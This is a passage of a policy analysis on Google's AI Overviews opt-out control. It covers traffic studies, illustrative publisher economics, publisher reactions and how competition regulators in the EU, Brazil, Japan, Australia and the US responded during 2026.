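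Google produced an AI Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, while people whose extension hid it made 0.61. AI Overviews therefore cut clicks by 38%, or 39.8% in the updated figures Agarwal and Sen gave in ProMarket. The click counts already include clicks on links inside the overview, which made up only about 8% of all clicks.

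Only overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them, affected clicks. Moving an overview lower might still not restore a site's traffic, because Google may choose the lower position for different kinds of search.

The loss across all searches was smaller, since most searches had no overview. The experiment's averages imply that total clicks fell by roughly 15%.

Google disputes that AI has greatly reduced overall traffic to websites. Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* said that total organic clicks had been "relatively stable" from one year to the next, that people were searching more, and that outside studies often used flawed methods. But people would have to search about 18% more to make up for a 15% fall in clicks per search. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in the number of searches between their two main groups, and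 the increase of up to 2% that Liz Reid described in court would not be enough. Total clicks could also stay stable while newspapers lose visits to forums or video sites.

The experiment also did not support Google's claim that AI Overviews send websites more engaged visitors. According to Search Engine Journal, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page whether or not people saw overviews, and roughly 18% of visits ended within ten seconds. People who saw overviews did not rate their searches as better or easier, though a survey may miss small savings in time.

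The Pew Research Center compared searches with and without AI summaries, using the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to a results page with a summary and on 15% of visits to a page without one. They clicked a link inside the summary 1% of the time.

Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software, compared click rates for 300,000 search terms, some of which triggered AI Overviews. Its April 2025 study found that top-ranking pages had a 34.5% lower click-through rate when an overview was present, according to EMARKETER's *Google’s UK-forced AI toggle gives publishers an opt-out without penalty*. Ahrefs's February 2026 update put the drop at 58%, a figure the marketing firm Something Inc. repeats.

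Neither comparison proves that AI summaries caused the difference, because Google does not show them at random. In Pew's data, they appeared on 8% of searches of one or two words but 53% of searches of ten words or more, as Fortune (2025) reported. Even without an AI summary, someone who types a long question might be content with an ordinary snippet, and so be less likely to click a link than someone who types a shop's name to reach its website.

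The experiment suggests this problem is modest. Among people who used Google as usual, searches with an overview averaged 40% fewer clicks than searches without one (0.38 against 0.63). That is close to the 38% difference Agarwal and Sen found by hiding overviews at random, so the type of search explained little of the gap in their sample. But the sample included only US users of Chrome on desktop computers, so an Indian publisher whose readers mostly use phones can't assume the same figure.

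Figures for whole sites or industries are harder to interpret. The traffic measurement company Similarweb found that the share of news searches that ended without a click rose from 56% to nearly 69% in the year after AI Overviews launched. The US publisher People Inc. lost 800 million visits from Google between early 2024 and early 2026, according to Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*. AI answers probably contributed to both trends, but changes in search rankings, the news or readers' habits could have contributed too.

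Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, argued that the experiment supplies the evidence Judge Mehta said he lacked when he refused publishers an opt-out. The experiment is good evidence of lost traffic but much weaker evidence for an opt-out as the remedy, because the extension removed the whole AI Overview, whereas a publisher that opts out removes only its own pages. Agarwal and Sen made this point themselves and suggested that more prominent links might preserve more traffic.

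### What one site gains or loses by leaving

For a publisher, the net change from opting out is the value of the clicks it regains from ordinary search results, plus any licence income it gains, minus the value of the clicks it loses from AI search features.

A hypothetical American gardening site has a guide to clearing weeds, and dozens of other sites give similar advice. A second hypothetical site, in India, publishes wholesale vegetable prices that its reporters collect each morning at markets nobody else covers. The figures that follow are illustrative.

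For each site, a million searches a month produce an AI answer that links to it. Those links bring the site 15,000 visits, and its ordinary listings in the same searches bring another 40,000, or four per 100 searches. Without the AI answer, the listings bring eight visits per 100 searches. (In the experiment, hiding an overview at the top of the page raised total clicks to websites by 88%.) Each visit is worth two cents.

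Google can still use other sites to answer 95% of the searches after the gardening site leaves, but only 40% after the price site leaves.

| Monthly change after opting out (illustrative) | Gardening site | Price site |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that no longer show an AI answer | 50,000 | 600,000 |
| Ordinary clicks regained | 2,000 | 24,000 |
| AI clicks lost | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Net clicks | −13,000 | +9,000 |
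| Value of net clicks | −$260 | +$180 |
| New licence income | $0 | $500 |
| Net change | −$260 | +$680 |

An AI company pays to license the price site's figures because it can no longer get them from Google's answers. Nobody has a reason to pay for the weed guide because the same advice is free elsewhere.

Counting only clicks, either site would break even if the AI answer disappeared from 37.5% of the searches. A small change in that percentage can matter more than a large change in the value of a visit, because the value of a visit affects only the size of the gain or loss.

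Many publishers have both exclusive and non-exclusive content. A newspaper's interview with a minister is exclusive for an hour or so, until competitors report what the minister said. Its recipes may never have been exclusive. The newspaper could withdraw one folder from AI search and leave another, but the trade-off in withdrawing the interview would change during the day.

### The figures a real publisher lacks

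Since 1 December, publishers have been able to look up their AI clicks. Wilson-Beales advised them to treat that number as the traffic an opt-out puts at risk rather than the traffic they would lose, because some of those readers might still find the site through its ordinary listing. The reports do not show how many lost readers would come back.

The most important figure a publisher lacks is how often Google would stop showing an AI answer if the publisher opted out. Google could estimate this by running the same searches with and without the site's pages. A publisher can repeat a few searches by hand, but the answers vary, and it cannot see what its readers see. The publisher also has no public market price for estimating licence income, since most deals are confidential.

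Google said in its December announcement, as quoted by Schwartz, that AI features send "billions of clicks to the web every week". Publishers can't use that total to measure how AI features affect their traffic, because it leaves out how many clicks the same searches would have produced without AI.

A publisher can learn something about the effects of opting out by trying it for a few weeks, and some site owners have. Shepard (2026), in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search*, concluded after opting out his own site that links in AI answers were "significantly more important than we thought". *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) described an opt-out test, possibly the same one, which also found that clicks on the site's regular listings may have risen. If the site regained none of its lost clicks, opting out would reduce its total by about a fifth,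 far more than the 8% average in the experiment would suggest.

Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews & AI Mode 0.9% Click-Through Rate*, reported on another small test in which clicks from the main web results fell after the opt-out, in contrast to the earlier test. The season or a ranking update could have caused either result, and the tests are too small to show what a typical site should expect.

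Larger tests may also be inconclusive. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Impressions Moved With No Clear Traffic Change In 10 Tests*, covered one company's experiments with changes to web pages. Most changes that moved AI impressions had no clear effect on organic traffic. A publisher would do best to withdraw one large folder from AI search, keep a similar one available, and compare the two over the same weeks.

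### Who has opted out

Neither Google nor the CMA appears to have published a count of sites that have opted out. The nearest thing to a forecast is an informal poll of search marketers on X in January 2026, before the control existed. Search Engine Land's *1/3rd of publishers say they will block Google Search AI-generative features* reports that 33.2% of about 350 respondents said they would block Google from using their content in AI answers, 41.9% said they would not, and the rest were unsure. The poll measured only stated intentions, and search marketers are hardly a representative sample of publishers.

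By the autumn, large publishers were more cautious. Chris Dicker, the chief executive of Candr Media, which owns the review site Trusted Reviews, said that "everyone is holding off" until they had click data. Carly Steven of the Daily Mail said it still mattered to be where users are. Josh Muncke, who leads the Economist Group's work on generative AI, said the company had not tested the control. All three comments appear in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

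Steven's remark is consistent with the Daily Mail publisher's earlier request that the CMA make Google obtain express consent. Under an opt-in rule, Google would have to persuade every publisher to join, and no newspaper would have to leave first while its competitors stayed.

Dicker had expected the data shortly before Black Friday, when a site that earns money from shopping advice would be reluctant to experiment. Google released it four days after Black Friday, with Christmas shopping under way. Some publishers may therefore wait until the new year, so low adoption in December would be a poor guide to what they will eventually do.

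Publishers outside the UK had similar doubts in June. Thomas Lue Lytzen of the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet told Digiday that many would stay in because "they fear the unknown". Phil Andraos of Reuters said his company would probably run tests but that there was not enough data to decide quickly.

The strongest criticism came from the US. Paul Bannister of Raptive called the opt-out "nonsensical" for publishers and doubted that anyone would use it. He wanted publishers to be able to stop Google from training on their work and from retrieving it to compose answers, and he thought the toggle was cosmetic. He was too pessimistic about retrieval for answers, which the control Google later released does stop. Jason Kint of Digital Content Next, a US publishers' association, objected that the remedy does nothing about content Google has already used for training. He put more hope in US litigation,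 including the magazine publisher Penske Media's case against Google.

UK trade bodies welcomed the right to opt out but wanted finer control. Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association complained that publishers must leave all of the AI search features or none. A magazine that gets useful visits from AI Mode but few from AI Overviews can't leave AI Overviews without also leaving AI Mode.

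Stuart Forrest, a former executive at the magazine publisher Bauer Media, also worried in the same Digiday article that if almost nobody opts out, Google can present that as proof that publishers are happy with AI search. But the gardening site in the example would stay in because opting out when other sites don't would cost it $260 a month, even if it would much prefer that AI Overviews did not exist.

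### Payment for staying

A right to withhold content can help a publisher that never uses it. If Google wants the price site's figures and the site could profitably opt out, Google has a reason to offer it something to stay.

Google pays some publishers. In December 2025 it announced a pilot programme for AI features in Google News, with partners including The Washington Post, The Guardian and The Times of India. But Tobitt (2026), citing the New York Post, writes in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* that Google reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opted out of AI Overviews.

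That condition would change the calculation. Suppose Google offers the price site $500 a month to stay, and no other company offers it anything. Leaving would still bring extra visits worth $180 a month, but the site would lose the $500, making it $320 a month worse off than if it stayed. It would therefore stay, and would be better off than before the control existed. A site with no offer from Google would gain nothing.

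The condition could be lawful even in the UK, because the CMA lets Google negotiate with publishers over their use of the control. A publisher might argue that losing a deal is a penalty for opting out. Google would answer that it has no reason to pay a publisher that withholds its content.

Agarwal and Sen expected licensing to favour large publishers, which have more bargaining power. They also pointed out that a payment may replace advertising revenue but not the other benefits of a visit, such as a new subscriber or knowledge of what readers want. A newspaper that accepted payment for lost visits could become more dependent on Google.

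Google can also reward publishers with traffic. It has made links in AI answers more prominent, and says that use of Preferred Sources, which lets people choose publishers they want to see more often, has grown sevenfold this year. According to Abu-Fadel, David Buttle, who founded SPUR, a publishers' coalition on AI standards, told Digiday that Google wants to send publishers just enough visitors to keep them from opting out, without paying them. The CMA had expected the control to strengthen Google's incentive to benefit publishers. If Buttle is right, the threat of opt-outs has already had some effect, though Google may have wanted better links anyway.

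DMG Media and the consumer group Which? urged the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. The CMA replied that the order would help correct the imbalance in bargaining power. The CMA also said it would monitor whether publishers could secure fair payment, and work on further measures if needed.

The CMA is right that a usable opt-out helps a publisher bargain. How much it helps depends on what Google would lose if that publisher left, which for most sites is very little. In their response to the CMA, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen objected that EU copyright law had given publishers a right to refuse or charge for the use of their content, but Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined that right.

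### Leaving together

Publishers would have more power if many of them opted out at once. The Decoder, a technology news site, argued that opt-outs would not slow down or weaken Google. That is fair when sites with easily replaced content opt out separately, but it would not hold if so many publishers opted out that Google's answers became noticeably worse.

Suppose ten gardening sites supply nearly all of the good advice on weeds, and each gets 15,000 clicks a month from Google's AI search. If one site opts out, it loses its clicks and the other nine may share them. If nine opt out, the tenth could collect most of the 150,000. Staying becomes more valuable as more sites opt out, so each has a reason to wait for the others to do it first. If all ten opted out, Google might stop answering these searches with AI, and all ten could regain ordinary visits.

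The worldwide control makes it more practical for publishers to leave Google's AI search together. If the control had applied only in the UK, ten American sites opting out together would hardly have affected Google or their own traffic. Now they can withdraw their advice from AI search in the United States, and return within a day or two if the attempt fails.

But Google can also look for replacements worldwide. If American gardening sites opted out, it could use British, Australian or Indian pages in English, along with forums and videos. A joint exit would be more likely to succeed in a language or subject with few sources. A handful of Danish newspapers probably supply much of the original reporting available in Danish, and the same may be true of local news in some Indian languages. Google could respond to a successful exit by paying the publishers, showing fewer AI answers, or limiting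 the control to UK readers.

Competition law restricts how publishers could organise this. Under Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, competitors may not agree to restrain trade unreasonably, and an agreement to withhold supplies until a buyer pays more can be illegal even if the buyer is far more powerful. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. Under India's Competition Act, agreements between competitors to limit supply or fix prices are presumed to harm competition.

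Each publisher can still decide for itself to opt out, even if it expects others to do the same. Trade associations can explain how the control works, lobby governments and complain to regulators together. They run a much greater risk if their members agree on a date to opt out or a price for opting back in.

US publishers have sought an antitrust exemption. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have let news organisations negotiate jointly with the largest platforms. A Senate committee approved it in 2022, but it did not become law. Publishers could also set up a joint licensing body, as songwriters and music publishers have done. Such a body is easier to defend in the US if its members remain free to make their own deals, but Google could then sign the publishers it most needs one at a time and leave the rest with little bargaining power.

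## June to December 2026: what regulators elsewhere did with Google's offer

Publishers that cannot safely act together can still ask a competition authority to act for them. When Google promised its opt-out in June 2026, authorities in several other countries were already examining its AI answers. Each then had to decide how much of its case the opt-out resolved.

### The European Commission's case

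The European Commission opened its investigation on 9 December 2025, seven weeks before the CMA proposed the UK rule. It is investigating under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans companies from abusing a dominant position, and the matching rule in the European Economic Area agreement. This is ordinary competition law, so the Commission must prove a breach before it can impose a remedy.

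The European Commission's announcement, *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, describes two possible abuses. Google may be imposing unfair terms on publishers by using their pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, when publishers can't refuse without risking their place in Search. It may also be giving itself privileged access to content, which would put developers of competing AI models at a disadvantage. Weaker competition from those developers would in turn harm publishers and everyone else.

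The case also covers YouTube. People who upload videos there have to let Google train AI models on those videos without payment, while YouTube's rules stop competitors from training on them. The opt-out control does not affect either practice.

Because the Commission opened the case, national competition authorities in the EU may no longer apply EU competition rules to the same conduct. The Commission has no legal deadline for finishing the case. Its case about Google's shopping service took almost seven years, from November 2010 to June 2017.

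Publishers have continued to file complaints. The European Publishers Council (2026), a trade group, filed one in February, arguing that Google was turning a service that sends readers to other sites into an "answer engine" that replaces publishers' journalism.

The Commission considered a similar opt-out from Google more than a decade before the UK order. In PPC Land's *European Commission opens probe into Google's AI content practices*, the competition lawyer Thomas Höppner compared the new case with 2013, when Joaquín Almunia, then the EU's competition commissioner, objected to a similar link between permissions. That year Google offered to let websites keep their content out of its specialised services, such as shopping and local search, without unduly affecting their ranking in general results. The offer was part of a wider settlement, which the Commission abandoned in 2014 after competitors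 and publishers objected. Google had also made a similar five-year promise to the US Federal Trade Commission in January 2013.

### What the Commission asked publishers

The Commission sent publishers its questionnaire about the opt-out in July. It asked whether they would use the control and what would influence their decision, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Reuters, which had seen the document, wrote that the answers could determine the outcome of the investigation.

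Publishers had to reply by 28 August, three days before Google released the control worldwide and three months before it began showing them clicks from AI features. Most could therefore only predict what they would do with a control they had never used. The Commission will have to ask publishers again if it wants evidence of how the control works in practice.

The question about motives may be more useful than the one about intentions, because a count of opt-outs would not show why publishers stay. A publisher that stays in AI search because it gets valuable visits there has made a free choice, whereas the gardening site in the earlier example stays because Google would use other sites to answer the same questions. Stanciuc made the related point that an opt-out gives publishers little control if they cannot realistically use it without losing traffic.

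The Commission also asked about the search box changes Google announced in May, which combine AI Overviews and AI Mode into one AI search. As Google merges more of its features, publishers give up more of the page by opting out, and it becomes harder for regulators to order a separate control for each feature.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have charged Google in this case or accepted a settlement. The most recent known development was another complaint, which five French trade groups announced on 29 October. They said they were taking evidence to Brussels about AI Overviews and AI Mode, which Google had launched in France on 22 July. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) quotes their objection that Google uses publishers' content "without any transparency or effective control being given to them". They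 wrote this two months after Google had given every site the opt-out, so they evidently do not consider it effective. Their public statement contains no traffic figures, and they have not published the complaint.

### What the Commission could still order

If the Commission decides to pursue Google for abuse, it must first send formal charges, called a statement of objections. Google can then inspect the file, reply in writing and ask for a hearing. In a final decision, the Commission can order any change in conduct that is proportionate and necessary to end the breach. It can also fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

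The opt-out would not necessarily protect Google from a fine. AI Overviews reached several EU countries in March 2025, about 17 months before Google released the opt-out worldwide. If Google's terms were unlawful during that time, the opt-out could shorten the breach, but Google would still have broken the law in those months.

The Commission could require more than the CMA did in several ways:

- **Finer controls.** It could order a separate choice for each AI feature, or bring the UK's page-level control to the EU.
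- **Separate crawlers.** Google called this a structural remedy in the UK. In EU law it would probably count as a change in conduct, because Google would not have to sell or split off a business, so the stricter conditions for structural remedies would not apply.
- **Payment.** It could order Google to negotiate fair terms with publishers whose pages it uses. Setting the price itself would be much harder, since a page's value to an AI answer varies from one search to the next.
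- **YouTube.** It could require a way for creators to refuse AI training, or end the ban on competitors' use of the videos.

The EU case differs most from the UK order on payment. The Commission's stated concern is that Google uses content without "appropriate compensation", and a publisher that stays in AI search because it would lose too much by leaving is still unpaid.

The Commission could also settle. Google would offer commitments, the Commission would consult interested parties, and it could then make the commitments binding without finding that Google broke the law. The existing control would be an obvious starting point for those commitments. A settlement could give EU publishers a binding opt-out sooner than a contested case, and the Commission could fine Google for breaking the commitments without having to prove an abuse. But publishers who wanted damages for earlier losses would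 have to prove in national courts that Google broke the law, because there would be no infringement decision to rely on.

### Other European routes to control or payment

The Digital Markets Act gives the European Commission another way to regulate AI answers. On 23 July 2026, midway through the questionnaire period, the Commission fined Google €460 million under the Act for favouring its own services in search results. A separate decision about Google Play brought that day's total to €890 million. *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (European Commission, 2026) takes note of Google's proposals for applying the search decision's principles to AI Overviews and AI Mode, and says that talks about them will continue.

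The European Publishers Council's *Leading European Publishers Welcome European Commission's DMA decision Against Google for Self-Preferencing* (2026) treats this as confirmation that the principles will apply to AI search. That goes slightly further than the Commission, which acknowledged proposals from Google without approving them and made no finding about AI Overviews.

*Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) explains the test for such a finding, as set out in the full decision. The Commission has to show that Google offers a service distinct from its search engine, that other companies offer similar services in the results, and that Google treats its own more favourably. Where a service's material comes from can help show that it is distinct. The Commission concluded that Google's panel of sports results was not ordinary search, partly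 because Google fills it mainly with data licensed from a few suppliers rather than by searching all websites.

AI Overviews draws on the whole index, so that reasoning does not cover it today, but the reasoning might apply if Google came to rely mainly on a group of paid publishers. Google would then be paying for content, as publishers want, but would find it harder to argue that its AI answers are simply search.

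The UK order lets publishers withhold their articles from AI answers. Even a finding against Google would not do that, because the rule against self-preference concerns how prominently Google places its own services. Such a finding could make Google move or shrink an AI answer, which might restore more clicks than an opt-out would. The Act also requires search engines to give businesses fair general conditions of access, and a publisher could argue that compulsory use in AI answers is unfair.

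In August, the French newspaper alliance Apig asked France's competition authority to make Google "respect the commitments made in 2022", according to Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026). In those commitments, Google promised to negotiate in good faith over payment for press content, for which EU copyright law gives publishers a specific right. In *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*, Stanciuc (2026) described the request as an attempt to force payment for AI Overviews.

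The French authority fined Google €250 million in March 2024 for breaching these commitments, partly because Google had used publishers' content to train its chatbot without telling them. It also criticised Google because, until the company introduced Google-Extended in September 2023, publishers could not refuse that use without affecting how their content appeared in other Google services. Apig is asking the authority to enforce promises Google has already made, which may avoid the rule that stops national authorities from pursuing conduct the Commission is investigating. Google could still argue that the two cases overlap.

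Copyright law could lead to payment for publishers without any finding about market power. On 3 November, an adviser to the EU's highest court gave an opinion in a case between Google and Like Company, a Hungarian website operator. He said the Gemini chatbot may breach copyright rules when it uses publishers' articles to answer questions, according to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026). The court often follows such opinions but does not have to. The case concerns Gemini rather than AI Overviews, though both base their answers on retrieved pages. If the judges decide that Google needs permission in advance, an opt-out would not satisfy the law, because it assumes permission until a publisher objects.

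### Brazil

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, began examining Google's use of news in 2019, when the dispute was about headlines and snippets. It effectively shelved the inquiry in 2024 for lack of evidence. In April 2026 it moved the matter to a full administrative proceeding because of AI summaries (Cousins, *Artificial intelligence*, International Bar Association, 2026).

CADE is considering whether Google uses its position in search to become dominant in AI answers at the expense of the news organisations that supply the material. The full proceeding lets it gather evidence, issue subpoenas, and ultimately impose remedies or fines, which Brazilian law caps at 20% of a company's revenue in the affected line of business. Simone Lahorgue Nunes, a lawyer in Rio de Janeiro, told Cousins that this might become a landmark case but noted that Brazil has less settled case law on exploitative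 abuse than the EU. Google said CADE's decision reflected a "misunderstanding" of its products.

The UK case has already come up in the Brazilian debate. In October, Fraga (2026) reported in *Google usa no Cade argumento já rejeitado na Europa sobre conteúdo jornalístico* that Google was defending itself at CADE with arguments the CMA had rejected about publishers' control over their content. O Globo, a newspaper with an interest in the outcome, made the same charge in *No cade, big tech agora ‘recicla’ argumentos rejeitados na europa* (2026), an article carried by the Latin American newspaper group GDA.

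Google may be entitled to repeat to CADE an argument that failed to persuade the CMA. CADE applies a different law to a different market, and it has to judge the controls available now, including one that did not exist when the CMA consulted. But Google can no longer expect later authorities to be unfamiliar with its claims.

### Japan and Australia

Japan's Fair Trade Commission decided in December 2025 to survey how AI search services use news articles. Japanese press reports named Google, Microsoft, the portal operator LY Corporation, OpenAI and Perplexity among the likely subjects. The commission can use a survey to identify possible breaches and tell companies how it interprets the law, but it must open a separate case before it can order anything. It does not appear to have ordered Google to provide an opt-out.

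The commission could use a rule with no close equivalent in the UK order. Japanese law forbids a company to abuse a superior bargaining position by imposing an unfair disadvantage on a weaker trading partner, whether or not the company dominates a market. A small news site that depends on one search engine for its readers might qualify for protection even if other sites do not. The usual penalty is 1% of the value of the two parties' transactions. That could be close to nothing when Google does not pay for the pages, so an order to change the terms would matter more than the penalty.

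The Australian government is concentrating on payment. Its proposed News Bargaining Incentive would charge large search and social media platforms 2.25% of their Australian revenue unless they reach commercial deals with news publishers. When the government announced the plan in December 2024, it said the charge would apply whether or not a platform carried news. Platforms therefore could not avoid paying by removing news, as Meta did in Canada.

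The government also said that platforms would be able to deduct more than they spent on deals. A platform that earned A$1 billion in Australia would owe A$22.5 million. If each dollar it paid publishers reduced the charge by A$1.50, deals worth A$15 million would eliminate the charge, and the platform would spend A$7.5 million less than if it paid the government.

Google's opt-out has almost no bearing on this plan, because the charge would depend on whether a platform has deals, not on whether publishers can refuse a particular use of their work. The plan could help publishers that the opt-out does not, such as a newspaper whose stories competitors quickly repeat. But it is a policy for news, so the operator of a gardening site would probably get nothing from it.

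### The United States

No US authority has required an opt-out. Judge Mehta's refusal to order one in September 2025 is still the leading decision, and it shows that the UK order can change little in a country with different legal tools. The UK process and Agarwal and Sen's traffic experiment have since supplied much of the evidence he lacked, but that evidence cannot connect an opt-out to Google's distribution contracts, which were the subject of the case.

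Google appealed in January 2026 and the government appealed in February. An appeals court normally relies on the evidence presented to the trial judge, so neither Google's new control nor the CMA's findings are likely to have much effect on the appeals.

Publishers brought their own cases over the link between search results and AI summaries, which Judge Mehta had declined to address. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued in September 2025. According to Cousins, Penske alleged that Google includes publishers in search results only if it can also use their articles in AI summaries, and that it would otherwise have to pay for them. Google called the claims "meritless" and said AI Overviews gave people new ways to discover content. Chegg, an online study service, had filed a similar suit that February.

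In early October, *Google vence batalha contra publishers por resumos de IA na busca* (Fraga, 2026) reported that the court had rejected both antitrust suits. For now, this closes the route that Jason Kint of Digital Content Next had considered more promising than the opt-out. Publishers face much the same bargaining problem in the UK and the US. The CMA could address it by setting rules for future conduct, whereas Penske had to persuade a court that Google had already broken the law.

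A US publisher depends more on Google's voluntary extension than a European one does. If Google limited the opt-out to UK readers next year, the European Commission could respond within its open case. A US publisher would need a new lawsuit, law or government case.

### What the UK case gives the next regulator

Because Google's opt-out control is already working, a regulator that starts now does not have to prove that an opt-out is possible and can test it instead of relying on forecasts. The regulator could ask a group of local publishers to withdraw some pages, then compare them with similar pages left in. It could also require Google to disclose how often its AI answers disappeared, which publishers cannot measure themselves.

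The CMA's published record is also a guide to Google's negotiating positions. Google first resisted page-level control and limits on fine-tuning, then said it could provide both, so another authority might reasonably treat Google's first account of what is feasible as an opening position.

The CMA kept confidential some of the Google evidence that would most help later regulators, including how far clicks fell in Google's own experiment. Competition authorities usually need a company's consent or a specific legal power to share confidential material, so an authority in Brazil or Japan would have to ask Google for much of this evidence itself.

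Google's decision to offer the control worldwide does not give authorities outside the UK any power to make Google keep it available in their countries. Brazil's CADE cannot fine Google for breaching a UK order, and the CMA has no duty to protect readers in Brazil. Each authority needs its own legal basis, which can take years to establish. Even under a law written for the purpose, the CMA took almost 17 months from the start of its SMS investigation to issue the order.

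As an easier first step, a regulator could ask Google to make the existing control legally binding for readers in its country and to extend it to new AI features. Google would have to build almost nothing, so it could hardly object to the cost. Publishers would see little immediate change, but Google could no longer withdraw the control there or fail to update it as its products changed. If Google refused, the regulator would learn how much the company values being free to do either.

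### Whether the opt-out has solved the problem

Google can now tell any authority that publishers have the choice they asked for. The argument is strong against a complaint that a site cannot leave AI answers without harming its ordinary listing. But most of the proceedings outside the UK also concern something else:

| Proceeding | What the opt-out helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
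| EU competition case | Refusing use in AI answers while staying in Search | Payment, YouTube, and Google's conduct before the release |
| French newspapers' request | Some bargaining power | Payment under the 2022 commitments |
| Brazil's proceeding | Control over use in AI answers | Payment, and news organisations' dependence on Google |
| Japan's survey | Control over Google's use of articles | Other companies' services, and fair terms for sites that stay |
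| Australia's proposed charge | Very little | Payment for news |
| US search case | Part of the opt-out the government wanted | Control by model and product, and any binding duty |

Google is also beginning to pay some publishers, which could help it resist compulsory payment. Fraga reported in September that Google was testing payments for significant use of content in AI answers, but that the criteria remained unclear (*Google começa a pagar publishers pelo uso de conteúdo em respostas*, 2026). By mid-October, Google had expanded its AI pilot in Google News to more than 400 publishers and signed a multiyear licensing deal with CNN (Fraga, *Google amplia piloto de IA do Notícias para mais de 400 editoras*, 2026).

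These deals show that Google can pay for content when it wants to. Outsiders don't know the terms, so they can't tell much about whether the price is fair. The four hundred publishers are a tiny fraction of the sites whose pages Google can use in its AI answers. A regulator considering payment for publishers would want to know how Google chose these ones, and whether any of them could have kept their deal after opting out.

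Other regulators could still decide to go no further than the UK settlement. If an authority wants separate crawlers, Google can point to the existing control and cite the CMA's conclusion that the two remedies would be about equally effective. Both remedies were only proposals before the UK order, but one now works, and a busy authority may prefer to copy it and end its case.

Regulators elsewhere could still go further than an opt-out. The CMA chose the less burdensome remedy under a UK legal test and on UK evidence, and it left open further work on payment. A year of experience could also weaken the case for stopping at an opt-out. If publishers in many countries say they want to opt out but cannot afford to, regulators will have a reason to go further that they did not have in June.

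### Should other countries copy it?

Publishers have the simplest case for copying the order. They depend on Google in much the same way in most countries, so the British protection would also be worth having elsewhere. Danielle Coffey of the News/Media Alliance had already asked for a full opt-out in the United States while the CMA was still consulting on its proposal. Similar rules could also suit Google, which has complained about the cost of rules that differ between countries. Google could implement a shared definition of grounding, or a common format for the figures it gives publishers, once instead of separately for each country.

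A regulator could copy the order's structure without adopting its limits. The rule about retaliation applies to search results everywhere, and the duty to keep controls up to date is meant to cover AI features that do not exist yet. Both would be useful in almost any country. The single setting that covers both training and grounding outside Search is less obviously worth copying, because many publishers wanted to sell one use and refuse the other.

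One objection is that a British authority has set terms for people it does not represent. The CMA counted only benefits from content shown in the UK. It did not have to consider whether a small-language press, or a country where most people search by phone, needed different terms. The US government objects more broadly to foreign digital rules, and in February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations single out American companies. A government that depends on trade with the United States may hesitate to copy the order, even if it supports the policy.

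The CMA limited the grounding control to readers in the UK and Google chose to offer it worldwide, so the complaint that Britain is regulating other countries is weak against the order as written. The concern about representation is harder to dismiss, because Danish or Indian publishers received a control designed around a British consultation and have no formal say if the CMA later changes or revokes the order.

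The other main objection is that the order binds Google but not its AI competitors. OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft also answer questions from publishers' pages, but they don't have to offer British publishers the same figures or attribution. Cousins reported Google's warning that the EU investigation "risks stifling innovation in a market that is more competitive than ever".

The CMA's reason for treating Google differently is that publishers can already refuse other companies without losing most of their search traffic. That supports an opt-out rule for Google alone, but it does less to explain why only Google should have to credit sources clearly, since a wrong credit in any company's answer can mislead a reader.

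A country that wants the same standards for every AI search service would need a general law, or a rule like Japan's that does not depend on dominance. Such a law would take longer to write and would cover small companies, for which detailed reporting is a heavier burden than for Google. It would also remain more useful if people moved from Google to AI assistants. A publisher might then depend too heavily on one of those assistants to block it, as with Google, and a rule that covers only Google would not help.
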